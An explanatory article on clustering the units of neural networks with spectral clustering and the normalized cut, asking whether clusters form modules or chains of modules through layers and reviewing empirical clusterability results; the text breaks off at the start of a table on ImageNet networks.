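# Clustering the units of a neural network, and why the clusters rarely join into pathways through its layers

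## What is a module in a neural network, and what would a chain of modules be?

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small, similar parts, and training, not a designer, determines what each part does. Clustering is one way to look for order in the trained network. A researcher represents the network as a graph, with its parts as nodes and some measure of how related they are as edges, then runs an algorithm that divides the graph into groups. Researchers hope that some of these groups will be modules, each with its own job. They do find such groups, but they much more rarely find a chain of them running from the network's input to its output, with each module supplying input to the next.

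### Units, layers and a picture of two digits

A neural network is made of units, also called neurons, arranged in layers. In the simplest design, the multilayer perceptron, a unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (its bias), and applies a simple rule to the total. The usual rule is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive totals unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The result is the unit's activation. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with every input, so units can be clustered on two quite different things, their weights or their activations.

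Image networks often use convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the whole picture. One filter's outputs at all positions make up a channel, which clustering studies usually count as one unit. Many designs also have skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next layer or two and add it back in later. To find out what a unit does, researchers often use ablation, or lesioning, which means switching the unit off, usually by setting its activation to zero, and measuring what gets worse.

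In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) squeezed pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, side by side into the space of one image. In one version of the dataset, the label is the last digit of the pair's sum, so a 7 beside an 8 has the label 5. They speculated that a network would benefit from devoting some units to the left half and others to the right, then combining the results. Ideally, such a network would have two columns of units running up through the layers, with no weights between them and an adding stage on top.

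Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* that the adding stage is easy to build by hand. Suppose each column ends in ten units, one per digit, and the unit for the digit in the picture is at 1 while the other nine are at 0. Give the next layer a hundred units, one for each pair of digits, each with a weight of 1 from its two digit units and a bias of −1. The unit for "7 and 8" gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 when both digits are present. Otherwise it gets 0 or −1, and the ReLU outputs 0. A single weight from that unit to the output for 5 completes the addition. This shows that a network can work this way, but not whether training produces one that does.

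### Dense wiring and distinct jobs

"Module" has two meanings that are often confused. A structural module is a set of units with strong connections to each other and weak connections to units outside the set. Filan and colleagues define their groups this way, using only the learned weights. They score a division by its normalized cut, or n-cut, which is low when little of each group's connection weight leaves the group. A functional module is a set of parts that does one identifiable job. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argue for this second meaning, because a group found from wiring or activity statistics need not match any subtask.

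In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) use four properties from the philosopher Jerry Fodor to decide what counts as a distinct job. By these criteria, the left column of the two-digit network should do only part of the task, reading one digit. It should respond only to its own kind of input, the left half of the image. Damage to it should not affect the reading of the right digit, and it should have little access to what happens in the other column.

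It would be convenient if structure guaranteed function, and Béna and Goodman tested this in close to ideal conditions. They built a network from two recurrent blocks (blocks whose units feed back on one another over several time steps) of 25 units each. Each block received its own digit, and the task called for the blocks to share roughly one bit, namely whether the two digits were both odd or both even or one of each. The experimenters controlled the fraction *p* of possible connections between the blocks that actually existed. For this layout the modularity score Q, which measures how far connections concentrate inside groups beyond what chance would give, is

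Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p).

Q runs from 0, when every cross-connection is present, to 0.5, when none is. At 0.4, about one in nine cross-connections remains. Even above that level, Béna and Goodman found only weak specialization in the blocks, whether they tried to read each digit out of each block's activity, ablated a block, or compared its activity across inputs. Specialization rose sharply only as Q neared its maximum. These networks are tiny, and the result depends on how many units they have and how related the two digits are, but it rules out inferring a block's function from the wiring diagram.

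The reverse failure is possible too. Two computations can run through the same unit and still use different weights. Csordás and colleagues describe units as mere "wires" for transmitting information, and therefore look for modules among weights. They freeze the trained network and learn an on/off switch for every weight, training the switches to turn off the weights that a chosen subtask does not need. One of their test networks had to output both *a* + *b* and *c* + *d* (modulo 100), with separate input and output units for each sum, much like the two columns. When they removed the weights that the first sum needed from a feedforward network, accuracy on that sum fell from 100% to 20% while accuracy on the second stayed at 94%, so the separation was largely real. However, they had to give this network one pair of numbers at a time, with zeros for the other pair, so the test does not show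 how the two computations interact when both run at once. In another task, where addition and multiplication used the same inputs and outputs, the two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the middle.

The literature uses the word "module" loosely. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) call any cluster of similar units a "module" as a working label, but say that this does not settle what a module is. It is safer to call whatever the algorithm returns a cluster, and to reserve "module" for a cluster with evidence that it does a distinct job.

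### Layer groups, spanning groups and chains

Even with good evidence of a job, there remains the question of where the members sit.

A layer group lies within one layer. Lange and colleagues cluster each hidden layer separately, so they can find only layer groups. Hod and colleagues sometimes cluster the whole network at once, but then split every cluster by layer into "subclusters" before testing them. In networks trained on the two-digit sums, almost all the first-layer subclusters responded mainly to one half of the image. These subclusters make up only the first layer of each column.

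A spanning group has members in several layers, but they need not form steps. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found an example in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that predicts the next piece of text. Six units in six different layers make the model prefer a word starting with a vowel after "an". Removing all six changed the predictions a great deal. The median KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities moved, was 4.99, where zero means no change. Keeping those six, plus four units that matter for almost everything, and removing the rest of the roughly 86,000 units of that type in the same layers gave a median of only 0.053. The group as a whole therefore affects the predictions, but on prompts where it was active, removing any one of the six did almost nothing. Shilov and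 colleagues call this arrangement "redundant voting". On this evidence, the six units form a spanning group but not a sequence of steps, since they all push the prediction the same way from different layers.

Specialization has also been found in much larger networks, but again without a demonstration that one module feeds another. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) picked out the 0.1% of units most important for each of 46 tasks in six language models. The tasks fell into four domains, which were language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Disrupting the units for one task cut accuracy by 25.9% on average on other tasks in its domain, compared with 2.5% on tasks in other domains. This is strong evidence that the units do distinct jobs, and they are spread over many layers. Language units also appear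 earlier than the rest, which Han and colleagues think suggests that the models parse a problem before reasoning about it. They may be right, but the order of the units is weaker evidence than showing that one set supplies the other.

A chain is a sequence of modules in successive layers, each feeding mainly the next, that together carry out one computation. In the two-digit network, units for strokes in the left half might feed units for larger shapes in the left half, which feed ten units for the left digit, which feed the adding stage. A language model could complete "The capital of the state containing Burlington is" by going from Burlington to Vermont and then from Vermont to Montpelier. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports an attempt to sort the parts active on this prompt into labelled groups. The group for Vermont, the middle step, was missing when the parts were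 single units but present when they came from a transcoder, a trained stand-in for a layer that does the layer's work with fewer parts active at a time.

The paths in *Cluster Paths* (2025) run through clusters of inputs rather than clusters of units. At each layer, the method groups inputs by the activation patterns they produce. It then describes an input by the sequence of clusters it falls into, such as cluster 2, then 5, then 1. Two pictures can follow the same path even if the network's units form no separate groups.

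### What a chain has to pass

Modules in a chain must be connected, and *Neural Sculpting* (Patil, Michael and Dovrolis, 2023) gives a rule for deciding which ones are. The method prunes a network, deleting the units and weights it can do without, and then clusters the units in each layer. It joins a cluster to one in the next layer if the second receives a large enough share of the first's outgoing connections and the first supplies a large enough share of the second's incoming connections. The threshold for both shares was 0.9 for small logical tasks and 0.6 for tasks with digits. In the two-digit network, the links within each column would pass easily. At the top, each column sends all its connections to the adding stage, but the adding stage gets only about half of its connections from either column, so the rule would leave it as a separate module. That seems right. A chain can lead into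 a junction, and the link there depends on each column feeding mainly the adding stage.

But connections in the weights can mislead. Patil and colleagues also trained unpruned networks on a task with four inputs and four outputs, in which the first two outputs depend only on the first two inputs and the last two only on the last two. They multiplied the sizes of the weights along each route from an input to an output, then added up the products. In networks with one hidden layer, the routes that crossed between the two halves of the task were significantly weaker than those that stayed within a half. With two or three hidden layers, this test found no significant difference, so it did not reveal the task's division in the weights. Yet the networks gave the right answers, so the signals along the crossing routes must have mostly cancelled out or been blocked by ReLUs that output zero.

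The modules of a chain must also be in use on the same inputs. This requirement is necessary but rather weak, as the two-digit network shows. Every image has a left digit and a right digit, so both columns are always in use, and a method that grouped units merely for being important together would merge the columns. Correlation between activations separates them better when the two digits are independent. But Filan and colleagues also made a version of the dataset in which both halves always show the same digit. There, the activations of a left-hand detector for 3 and a right-hand detector for 3 would be correlated even with no weights between them.

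The hardest test is whether a causal effect passes from step to step. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, run the network with only one cluster on, to see whether it is sufficient for some answer, and with only that cluster off, to see whether it is necessary. Both interventions test one cluster at a time, but a chain requires testing the link between modules. Suppose an experimenter ablates the first module of the left column. The second module of that column should then lose its information about the left digit, the right column should be unaffected, and the final sum should be wrong in the way a misread left digit would make it. Restoring the second module's activations to their values in the undamaged run should then bring back the correct answer. If it does not, some of the effect bypassed the second module.

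A chain with no alternative route should fail when one of its units is removed, so the six "an" units do not look like one. But in another Llama group, which copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single unit raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. That result is equally consistent with a chain and with a group that has one dominant unit. Shilov and colleagues leave open which of their groups are successive steps and which only reinforce a shared direction.

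### Why anyone wants chains, and why their absence is odd

A network divided into pathways could be studied part by part. Filan and colleagues argue that this would make the network more transparent, because an investigator could inspect each module and then combine what she learned. Golechha and colleagues add that many existing tools, such as those that search for the connections behind a given behaviour, take less work to apply when the pieces are small and do not interact. In the two-digit network, once someone has checked that both columns read digits correctly, they only need to test the adding stage on a hundred pairs of digits, instead of on every possible image. Groups of units within single layers that do not join into pathways help far less, because the investigator still has to work out how they combine.

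Lange and colleagues observe that distinct functions often have to share information. Knowing what an object is helps to find where it is in a cluttered scene, and knowing where it is helps to identify it. Strict separation could therefore make a network worse at its task, which is a fair reason to expect some connections between columns in real problems. But it poorly explains the absence of columns when a task has two independent halves, because columns are possible there. Patil and colleagues trained networks to name two digits side by side, with separate outputs for each, and pruned them as far as accuracy allowed. In 33 of 36 trials, the result was two completely separate modules. Their ordinary networks with more than one hidden layer showed no such division on the four-input task.

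So the puzzle is why clustering so often finds groups with some claim to a job and so seldom finds them joined into chains, even where a chain would suit the task. There are five main candidates:

- Many procedures cluster one layer at a time, or cut larger clusters up by layer, and may miss chains that exist.
- Units that respond to the same inputs are often not the units that affect the same outputs, so the groups on the two sides of a layer may fail to line up.
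- Skip connections give a unit an effective link, or virtual weight, to units in any later layer, so a module need not feed mainly the next one.
- Networks can store more features than they have units by overlapping them (superposition), and then no group of whole units need match a step of the computation.
- The number of routes multiplies with every layer, and a small leak at each step can blur a pathway that is clear over two layers.

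## How does spectral clustering divide a network into groups?

Filan and colleagues find clusters with spectral clustering, which divides a graph using the eigenvectors of a matrix made from its edges. Their version comes from image processing. In *Normalized Cuts and Image Segmentation*, Shi and Malik (2000) treated the pixels of a photograph as nodes, weighted the edges between nearby pixels by how alike they looked, and split the graph into regions. Filan and colleagues instead use edges to represent one unit feeding another, which greatly affects which groups the method can find.

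### From weights to a graph

The weight graph of a multilayer perceptron has a node for every unit, including the input pixels and the outputs. Each nonzero weight between two units in neighbouring layers becomes an edge, and there are no other edges. The edge's weight is the absolute value of the network's weight, so −0.9 and 0.9 both become 0.9. The adjacency matrix A is a table of these edge weights, with a row and a column for each unit. Filan and colleagues drop any unit that pruning has left without connections, since it no longer does anything.

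In a convolutional network the nodes are channels, and one channel feeds another through a small grid of weights, often three by three. The edge weight is the sum of the absolute values in that grid (its L1 norm). Using the square root of the sum of squares instead gave essentially the same results. The graph includes only the hidden convolutional layers, not the input or the fully connected layers at the end.

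Many of these networks also use batch normalization, a step between layers that divides each channel's output by its running standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned factor, γ. With a standard deviation of 0.25 and a γ of 1, a weight of 0.5 acts like a weight of 2. Filan and colleagues rescale the weights to these effective values before they build the graph.

### Scoring a division

The degree of a unit is the sum of its edge weights, and the volume of a group, vol(X), is the sum of its members' degrees. Write W(X, X̄) for the total weight of the edges between group X and the rest of the graph. The normalized cut of a division into k clusters is then

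n-cut(X₁, …, Xₖ) = W(X₁, X̄₁)/vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ, X̄ₖ)/vol(Xₖ).

Each term is the share of one cluster's edge weight that goes to other clusters. The score runs from 0, when there are no edges between clusters, to k, when there are no edges inside them. Hod and colleagues put a factor of ½ in front of the formula, following von Luxburg's *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007). This halves every score but does not change which division is best.

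Choosing the division that cuts the least edge weight tends to slice off single nodes, as Shi and Malik point out. Suppose a network has two layers and two columns, with ten units per column in each layer. Each unit has edges of 0.1 to the ten units of its own column in the other layer, and edges of 0.01 to the ten units of the other column in that layer. Separating the columns cuts 200 edges of 0.01, a total of 2, while slicing off one unit cuts only 1.1. Minimizing the cut weight therefore favors slicing off the unit. Minimizing the n-cut favors separating the columns, which scores about 0.18. Slicing off one unit scores about 1.03, because all of that unit's edge weight is cut.

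Filan and colleagues also interpret the n-cut in terms of probability. Cutting every edge in the middle would leave each unit with a set of stubs, each keeping the weight of the whole edge. If we then pick one of the k clusters at random, and one of its stubs with probability proportional to weight, the chance that the stub's edge leads out of the cluster is the n-cut divided by k. Before training, their perceptrons had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4 with 12 clusters, so the edge would lead out about 86% of the time. Every cluster counts equally, so a cluster of five units adds as much to the n-cut as a cluster of five hundred with the same share of its edge weight leading out.

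Meilă and Shi's *A Random Walks View of Spectral Segmentation* (2001) interprets the n-cut similarly, using a walker that moves from node to node and favours heavy edges. When a division has a low n-cut, the walker rarely crosses from one cluster to another. *Unifying equivalences across unsupervised learning, network science, and imaging/network neuroscience* (2025) explains that minimizing the n-cut is equivalent to maximizing a version of the modularity score Q that divides each cluster's contribution by its volume.

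A network can have a low n-cut because a few small groups of units have almost no connection to the rest, even if the network as a whole does not divide well. Some of the perceptrons that Filan and colleagues trained with L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights, scored close to zero for this reason. The researchers thought these scores misrepresented most of each network, so they retrained the perceptrons until the scores were well above zero.

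### Six units by hand

Take a network with three layers of two units each. L1, L2 and L3 form a left column, and R1, R2 and R3 form a right column. Weights within a column have size 0.9 and weights between columns have size 0.1, with any mixture of signs. The adjacency matrix, with each unit's degree at the end of its row, is:

| | L1 | L2 | L3 | R1 | R2 | R3 | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
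| L1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| L2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 2 |
| L3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| R1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| R2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| R3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

The left column has a volume of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Four edges of 0.1 leave it, so its leak is 0.4/4 = 0.1. The right column is the same, and the n-cut is 0.2. Other divisions do much worse:

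| Division | Edge weight cut | Leaks | n-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left column and right column | 0.4 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.2 |
| L1 and everything else | 1 | 1 and 0.14 | 1.14 |
| First layer and the other two layers | 2 | 1 and 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Middle layer and the two outer layers | 4 | 1 and 1 | 2 |

### What the eigenvectors do

There are only 31 ways to divide six units into two clusters, so a person could score them all by hand. The perceptrons that Filan and colleagues trained on digits have 1,818 units, which can be divided in far too many ways to score each one. Shi and Malik include a proof that minimizing the n-cut is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm finds the best division quickly for every large graph.

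Spectral clustering gets around this by first giving each unit a number instead of a cluster. Suppose there are two clusters of equal volume, and let f be 1 for units in one and −1 for units in the other. Then the n-cut equals

Σ Aᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)² / Σ dᵢ fᵢ²,

where the top sum runs over edges, the bottom sum runs over units, and dᵢ is the degree of unit i. In the example, only the four edges between columns contribute to the top. Each adds 0.1 × 2² = 0.4, for a total of 1.6, and dividing by the total degree of 8 gives 0.2 again. (Clusters of unequal volume need a different pair of values, but the formula still works.)

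The difficulty comes from allowing f only two values. If f can take any values, as long as they sum to zero when weighted by degree, standard linear algebra finds the minimum. The answer is an eigenvector of the normalized Laplacian,

L_norm = D⁻¹(D − A),

where D is the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a list of numbers by this matrix subtracts from each unit's number the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers. For an eigenvector, the result is the original list multiplied by a constant, the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is small, each unit's number is close to the average for its neighbours, so the numbers change mainly where the edges are weak.

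The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, because one solution is to give every unit the same number. That solution doesn't separate the clusters. The second smallest eigenvalue in the example is 0.2, and its eigenvector gives 1 to every left unit and −1 to every right unit. The eigenvalue can be checked at L1, whose neighbours average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, which differs from L1's own number by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

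The full list of eigenvalues is 0, 0.2, 1, 1, 1.8 and 2. The eigenvalue of 2 belongs to the worst division in the table, which separates the middle layer from the outer two. In any network without skip connections, every edge joins an odd-numbered layer to an even-numbered one, so separating odd layers from even ones always gives an eigenvalue of 2, the largest possible value. The algorithm starts with the smallest eigenvalues.

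To make k clusters, the algorithm takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. These give each unit k numbers, which serve as its coordinates. The k-means algorithm then groups the points. It places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing. In the example, the left units all sit at (1, 1) and the right units all sit at (1, −1), so k-means separates them easily. On real networks, different random starting positions for the centres can give different groups. Filan and colleagues used ten starts for most networks but a hundred for large ones trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs, because the clusters in those networks were less stable.

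Two units in the same layer can end up in the same group even though they never share an edge. If they have similar connections to the neighbouring layers, their neighbours' coordinates have similar averages, so the two units get similar coordinates.

Researchers have to choose k, the number of clusters. Von Luxburg describes a rule of thumb, which is to pick a k where the first k eigenvalues are very small and the next is much larger. In the example, the jump from 0.2 to 1 correctly suggests two clusters. Filan and colleagues instead fixed k at 12 for their main experiments, and found similar patterns in their perceptrons with 4, 7 and 10 clusters, but not with 2.

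### Why the answer is only approximate

The column division in the example is the best one. Allowing f to take more values cannot raise the minimum, so no division into two clusters can score below 0.2, which is the columns' score. More generally, no division into k clusters can have an n-cut below the sum of the k smallest eigenvalues. A researcher can compare the clusters' score with this sum to see how much better another division might be.

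In the example, every unit has 90% of its edge weight within its own column. In real networks, this share differs from unit to unit, so the entries of an eigenvector usually spread out over many values, and k-means is used to group them into clusters. Von Luxburg warns that there is "no guarantee whatsoever" that the result is close to the best division, and sees nothing principled about using k-means for the last step.

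Spectral clustering is known to fail on a graph shaped like a ladder with half its rungs missing. The score here is similar to the n-cut but divides by the number of nodes in each cluster instead of their volume. The best division cuts both rails halfway along, which severs only two edges. The corresponding spectral algorithm instead separates one rail from the other by cutting every remaining rung, and its result gets worse relative to the best division as the ladder gets longer. This particular mistake might help someone looking for columns in a network, but it shows that the algorithm can choose a division whose score is far above the minimum.

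The method is more dependable when the clusters are nearly separate. If there are no edges between k connected groups, the first k eigenvalues are all 0 and the units of each group have identical coordinates. Weak edges between the groups disturb those coordinates only slightly, provided there is a large gap between the kth eigenvalue and the next. Macgregor and Sun (2022), in *A Tighter Analysis of Spectral Clustering, and Beyond*, turn this into a guarantee for clusters of roughly equal volume. It limits the total volume of the misplaced nodes, and the limit tightens as the ratio

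(eigenvalue k + 1) / (leak of the leakiest cluster in the best division)

grows. Their advance is that the ratio does not have to grow with the number of clusters, as most earlier proofs required. But it does have to be at least 4,352. Since no eigenvalue exceeds 2, every cluster in the best division would have to leak less than 0.05% of its edge weight.

The six-unit network has a ratio of only 10, and the algorithm still solves it perfectly, so the condition is much stricter than necessary. But the guarantee is of little use for trained networks. In the digit perceptrons of Filan and colleagues, an average of about 70% to 84% of a cluster's edge weight connected it to other clusters. When clusters are this strongly connected to each other, the algorithm may return clusters that are far from the best available, so failing to find columns is weak evidence that there are none.

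### What the weight graph leaves out

The graph uses the absolute values of the weights, so it doesn't distinguish exciting a unit from inhibiting it. A unit with weights of 1 and 1 adds its two inputs, and a unit with weights of 1 and −1 subtracts one from the other, but the graph is the same in both cases. Routes that cross between groups also count in full towards the leak, even when their effects cancel out.

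The graph also omits the biases. In the hand-built adding stage for two digits, changing the bias of the "7 and 8" unit from −1 to 0 would make it respond to either digit alone. The stage would then add incorrectly, even though the graph's edges would be unchanged.

Conversely, the graph can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. If L2 in the six-unit example uses a ReLU, its bias and incoming weights can be multiplied by ten and its outgoing weights divided by ten. The two changes cancel out, so the network's output stays the same, but the n-cut of the columns rises from 0.2 to 0.31. When Filan and colleagues train networks to be more clusterable, they remove this freedom by rescaling each hidden unit's incoming weights and bias to a fixed overall size and adjusting its outgoing weights to compensate. Their basic method of building the graph doesn't include this step.

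The most important omission for finding modules is the lack of edges between units in the same layer. A cluster within one layer therefore has no internal weight, and its leak is always 1, the worst possible score. Even if the ten units that identify the left digit in the two-digit network passed every test for having a distinct job, they would score no better than ten random units from the same layer. To score well, a cluster has to include units from neighbouring layers, though two layers can be enough.

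This is a property of the graph, and the same mathematics can give quite different groups when the edges represent something else. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) also uses a normalized Laplacian built from absolute weights, but it takes one layer at a time and groups units that receive input from similar sources. With edges defined this way, a group within a single layer can score very well. In one task with four inputs, a fully modular layer should have one eigenvalue near 0 for each of its four groups and the rest near 1.

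### The activation graph

Hod and colleagues use the weight graph too, but they also build an activation graph, whose edges depend on the units' activations when the network runs. They show the network a set of images and record each unit's value before the ReLU. For a convolutional channel, they add up the absolute activations at all positions to get one number per image. They then compute the Spearman correlation between every pair of units and use its square as the edge weight. Spearman correlation compares ranks, so it equals 1 if ordering the images from weakest to strongest response gives the same order for both units, even if the relationship between their responses is not linear.

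They use the values from before the ReLU because the ReLU sets every negative value to zero, and how far a value falls below zero may carry information about whether the feature the unit detects is present.

The activation graph is much denser than the weight graph. The perceptrons have four hidden layers of 256 units, so the weight graph has at most 196,608 edges between hidden units. The activation graph can have an edge for each of the 523,776 pairs of hidden units, including 130,560 pairs within a single layer. A group of units from one layer can therefore have a low leak. For example, suppose two units in a layer respond to the left digit and two respond to the right, with a correlation of 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 between pairs. The edge weights are then 0.81 and 0.01, and if these four units are the whole graph, each pair has a leak of about 0.02. In the weight graph, each pair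 would have a leak of 1, because no edges connect units in the same layer.

Squaring removes the sign here as well, so a correlation of −0.9 gives the same edge as a correlation of 0.9. A unit that switches on in response to a feature and one that switches off will tend to end up in the same cluster. Near-duplicate units will too, and Hod and colleagues expect such redundancy to appear more in the activation graph than in the weight graph.

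The activation graph can also join units at very different depths. A unit in the first hidden layer may share a heavy edge with one in the fourth, and the two can form a tight cluster without any unit from the layers between them. In the weight graph, the same pair would have a leak of 1. An activation cluster can therefore span many layers without containing a route through them, and its members may have no connection at all, like the left-hand and right-hand detectors for 3 in the dataset of matching digits. A cluster in the weight graph needs connections between its members to score well, but those connections may carry little or no signal on the inputs the network receives.

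## Are the clusters better than chance, and do they do distinct jobs?

Spectral clustering returns as many clusters as the researcher asks for, even from a graph with random weights, so getting twelve clusters from a network is no evidence that it has twelve parts. For the clusters to count as parts, the division has to be better than the one the algorithm would find in a comparable random network, and the clusters have to do different things. Most of the measurements come from Filan, Hod and their collaborators, who published between 2020 and 2022 and worked only on image networks. Other groups have since run related tests on language models.

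### Comparing a network with its own shuffled weights

Filan and colleagues use the n-cut to measure clusterability in two ways. A network's absolute clusterability is its n-cut, with a lower n-cut meaning a more clusterable network. Its relative clusterability depends on how that n-cut compares with those of shuffled copies. They make each copy by randomly rearranging the trained weights within each layer, then build its graph and cluster it. In convolutional networks, they shuffle the edges between channels. Shuffling keeps each layer's mix of large, small and zero weights but removes the pattern of which unit connects to which.

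They usually made 50 copies of each network. If the real network has a lower n-cut than all 50, the p-value is 1/51 (just under 0.02), the lowest possible with 50 copies.

This baseline is needed because random networks can have quite low n-cuts. If we divided a network into four arbitrary groups of equal volume, ignoring the weights, each group would keep about a quarter of its edge weight, so the n-cut would be about 3. But when Filan and colleagues shuffled pruned digit networks and clustered them into four, the average n-cut was only 2.04. This is partly because the algorithm finds divisions that have low n-cuts by chance. The layered structure also lowers the n-cut, since a cluster made of two whole neighbouring layers keeps all the weight between them, even if the weights are random.

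### Perceptrons trained on digits and clothes

Filan and colleagues trained perceptrons with four hidden layers of 256 units on MNIST or on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, and measured the n-cut with 12 clusters before and after pruning away 90% of the weights. They also tried three common additions to training. Dropout switches off random units at each training step, an L1 penalty discourages a large total of absolute weights, and an L2 penalty discourages a large total of squared weights. These are the MNIST results, averaged over five networks of each kind, to set beside the 10.2 to 10.4 of untrained networks:

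| Training | Pruned? | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | No | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty | No | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 penalty | No | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 |
| Plain | Yes | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | Yes | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty | Yes | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
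| L2 penalty | Yes | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

Every network without an L1 or L2 penalty had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles, and the same was true on Fashion-MNIST. Pruning lowered the n-cut of the plain networks from 10.02 to 8.88, but it lowered that of their shuffles almost as much, from 10.17 to 9.18, presumably because a graph with fewer edges is easier to divide. The gap between the networks and their shuffles grew only from 0.14 to 0.30. Pruning with dropout widened it to 0.90, possibly because dropout makes a network store the same information in several units.

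The L1 results are strange because the pruned networks had about the same n-cut as untrained ones, while their shuffles scored only 2.72. A likely reason is that an L1 penalty leaves a few large weights among many tiny ones. Shuffling scatters the large weights, which can leave small groups of units almost cut off from the rest, with very low leaks. In the trained network, the large weights probably run through the same units and keep the graph connected. If so, the L1 networks fail the comparison mainly because their shuffles are unusually easy to divide.

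The small size of the gaps is easier to see with four clusters. Filan and colleagues trained ten pruned MNIST networks and made 320 shuffles of each. The networks averaged 2.000 and the shuffles 2.042, which means the average cluster sent 50.0% of its edge weight to other clusters in the networks and 51.1% in the shuffles. Seven of the ten networks scored lower than all their shuffles, because the shuffles varied little (their standard deviation was 0.017). With dropout, the averages were 1.840 and 2.039, or 46% and 51%, and all ten networks scored lower than all their shuffles. With two clusters, none of the networks scored lower than all their shuffles.

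*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the study, gives a range of 2.3 to 2.45 for untrained networks with four clusters. Training and pruning together therefore reduced the average leak from around 60% to 50%. The paper calls the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense", which seems right. It also includes a less favourable case that the later version leaves out. Of ten perceptrons trained without dropout on shrunken greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, only one scored better than all its shuffles, and five scored worse than all of theirs. With dropout, nine of ten scored better than all their shuffles.

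### Where the extra clusterability comes from

Filan and colleagues tested whether training makes networks more clusterable regardless of the data. They trained perceptrons on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, which the networks couldn't learn. After pruning, the networks' n-cut was 9.34, and the shuffles averaged 9.33. Training for 1,000 passes through the data before pruning, instead of 20, made no difference. With only 3,000 noise images and longer training, the networks memorized every label, and all ten were more clusterable than their shuffles, with an average n-cut of 8.75 compared with 9.15.

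So clusterability depends on learning something, even if the task has no parts. Random labels on random noise have no strokes, shapes or halves for different units to specialize in, but memorizing them produced a slightly bigger gap than learning to read digits (0.41 against 0.30). This is a good reason not to treat a low n-cut as a sign that clusters do distinct jobs.

Which connections survive pruning explains only part of the gap. When Filan and colleagues shuffled only the nonzero weights and left the zeros in place, the shuffled copies had lower n-cuts than fully shuffled ones, but the trained networks had lower n-cuts than either. The ordinary shuffle is also open to the objection that it evens out the number of connections per unit as well as destroying any groups. Shuffling only the nonzero weights avoids this problem because each unit keeps the connections it had.

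Filan and colleagues used the two-digit datasets to test whether a task with two halves produces more clusterable networks. After pruning, the networks that added two digits had an n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffles, while those that only named a pair of matching digits had 8.92 against 9.04. The larger gap for the adding networks is what we would expect if they had begun to form columns. But with pictures of clothes, the gaps were 0.41 and 0.35, and the adding networks had the higher n-cut. Filan and colleagues conclude that adding makes networks more clusterable relative to their shuffles, but not in absolute terms.

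We can't tell from these scores whether the networks had two columns. Dividing a network into twelve clusters would split even two completely separate columns into about six pieces each, and each piece could have strong connections to the rest of its column. A network with columns could therefore have a high n-cut.

The gap was much bigger on another task, in which the network received two numbers, *x* and *y*, and had to output 512 different polynomials, each a sum of terms such as *x*² or *xy*². There are only eight terms apart from the constant, and each appears in half of the polynomials, so it would make sense to compute each term once and then add the terms in different combinations. Pruned networks scored 8.01 and their shuffles 9.30.

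Filan and colleagues also thought that different regions of a network might handle different types of input. To test this, they mixed MNIST with images of vertical lines, which the network had to count. If each type of input had its own region, a network trained on the mixture should have had a lower n-cut than one trained on either dataset alone. With pruning but no dropout, the n-cut was 7.96 for the mixture, 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits. This is only modest evidence against the idea, because the line dataset is very artificial.

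### Convolutional networks

Small convolutional networks behaved differently. On MNIST, pruning without penalties left them less clusterable than their shuffles, with an n-cut of 10.46 against 10.03. Filan and colleagues also adapted the adding task by putting the two images in separate input channels instead of side by side. Adding still gave somewhat lower n-cuts than naming, but most of the networks had at least one shuffle with an n-cut as low as their own or lower.

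A medium-sized VGG network, which is a plain stack of convolutional layers, did better on CIFAR-10, but only with both dropout and pruning, scoring 6.34 against 7.98. When trained as usual with dropout and an L2 penalty, one of five networks beat all its shuffles before pruning, and four of five did afterwards. Pruning, unlike dropout, was not standard practice for such networks.

The largest networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and Filan and colleagues compared each one with 100 shuffled versions of itself. ResNets have skip connections, and Inception-V3 has parallel branches in its layers.

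| Network | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Average leak | Average leak in shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
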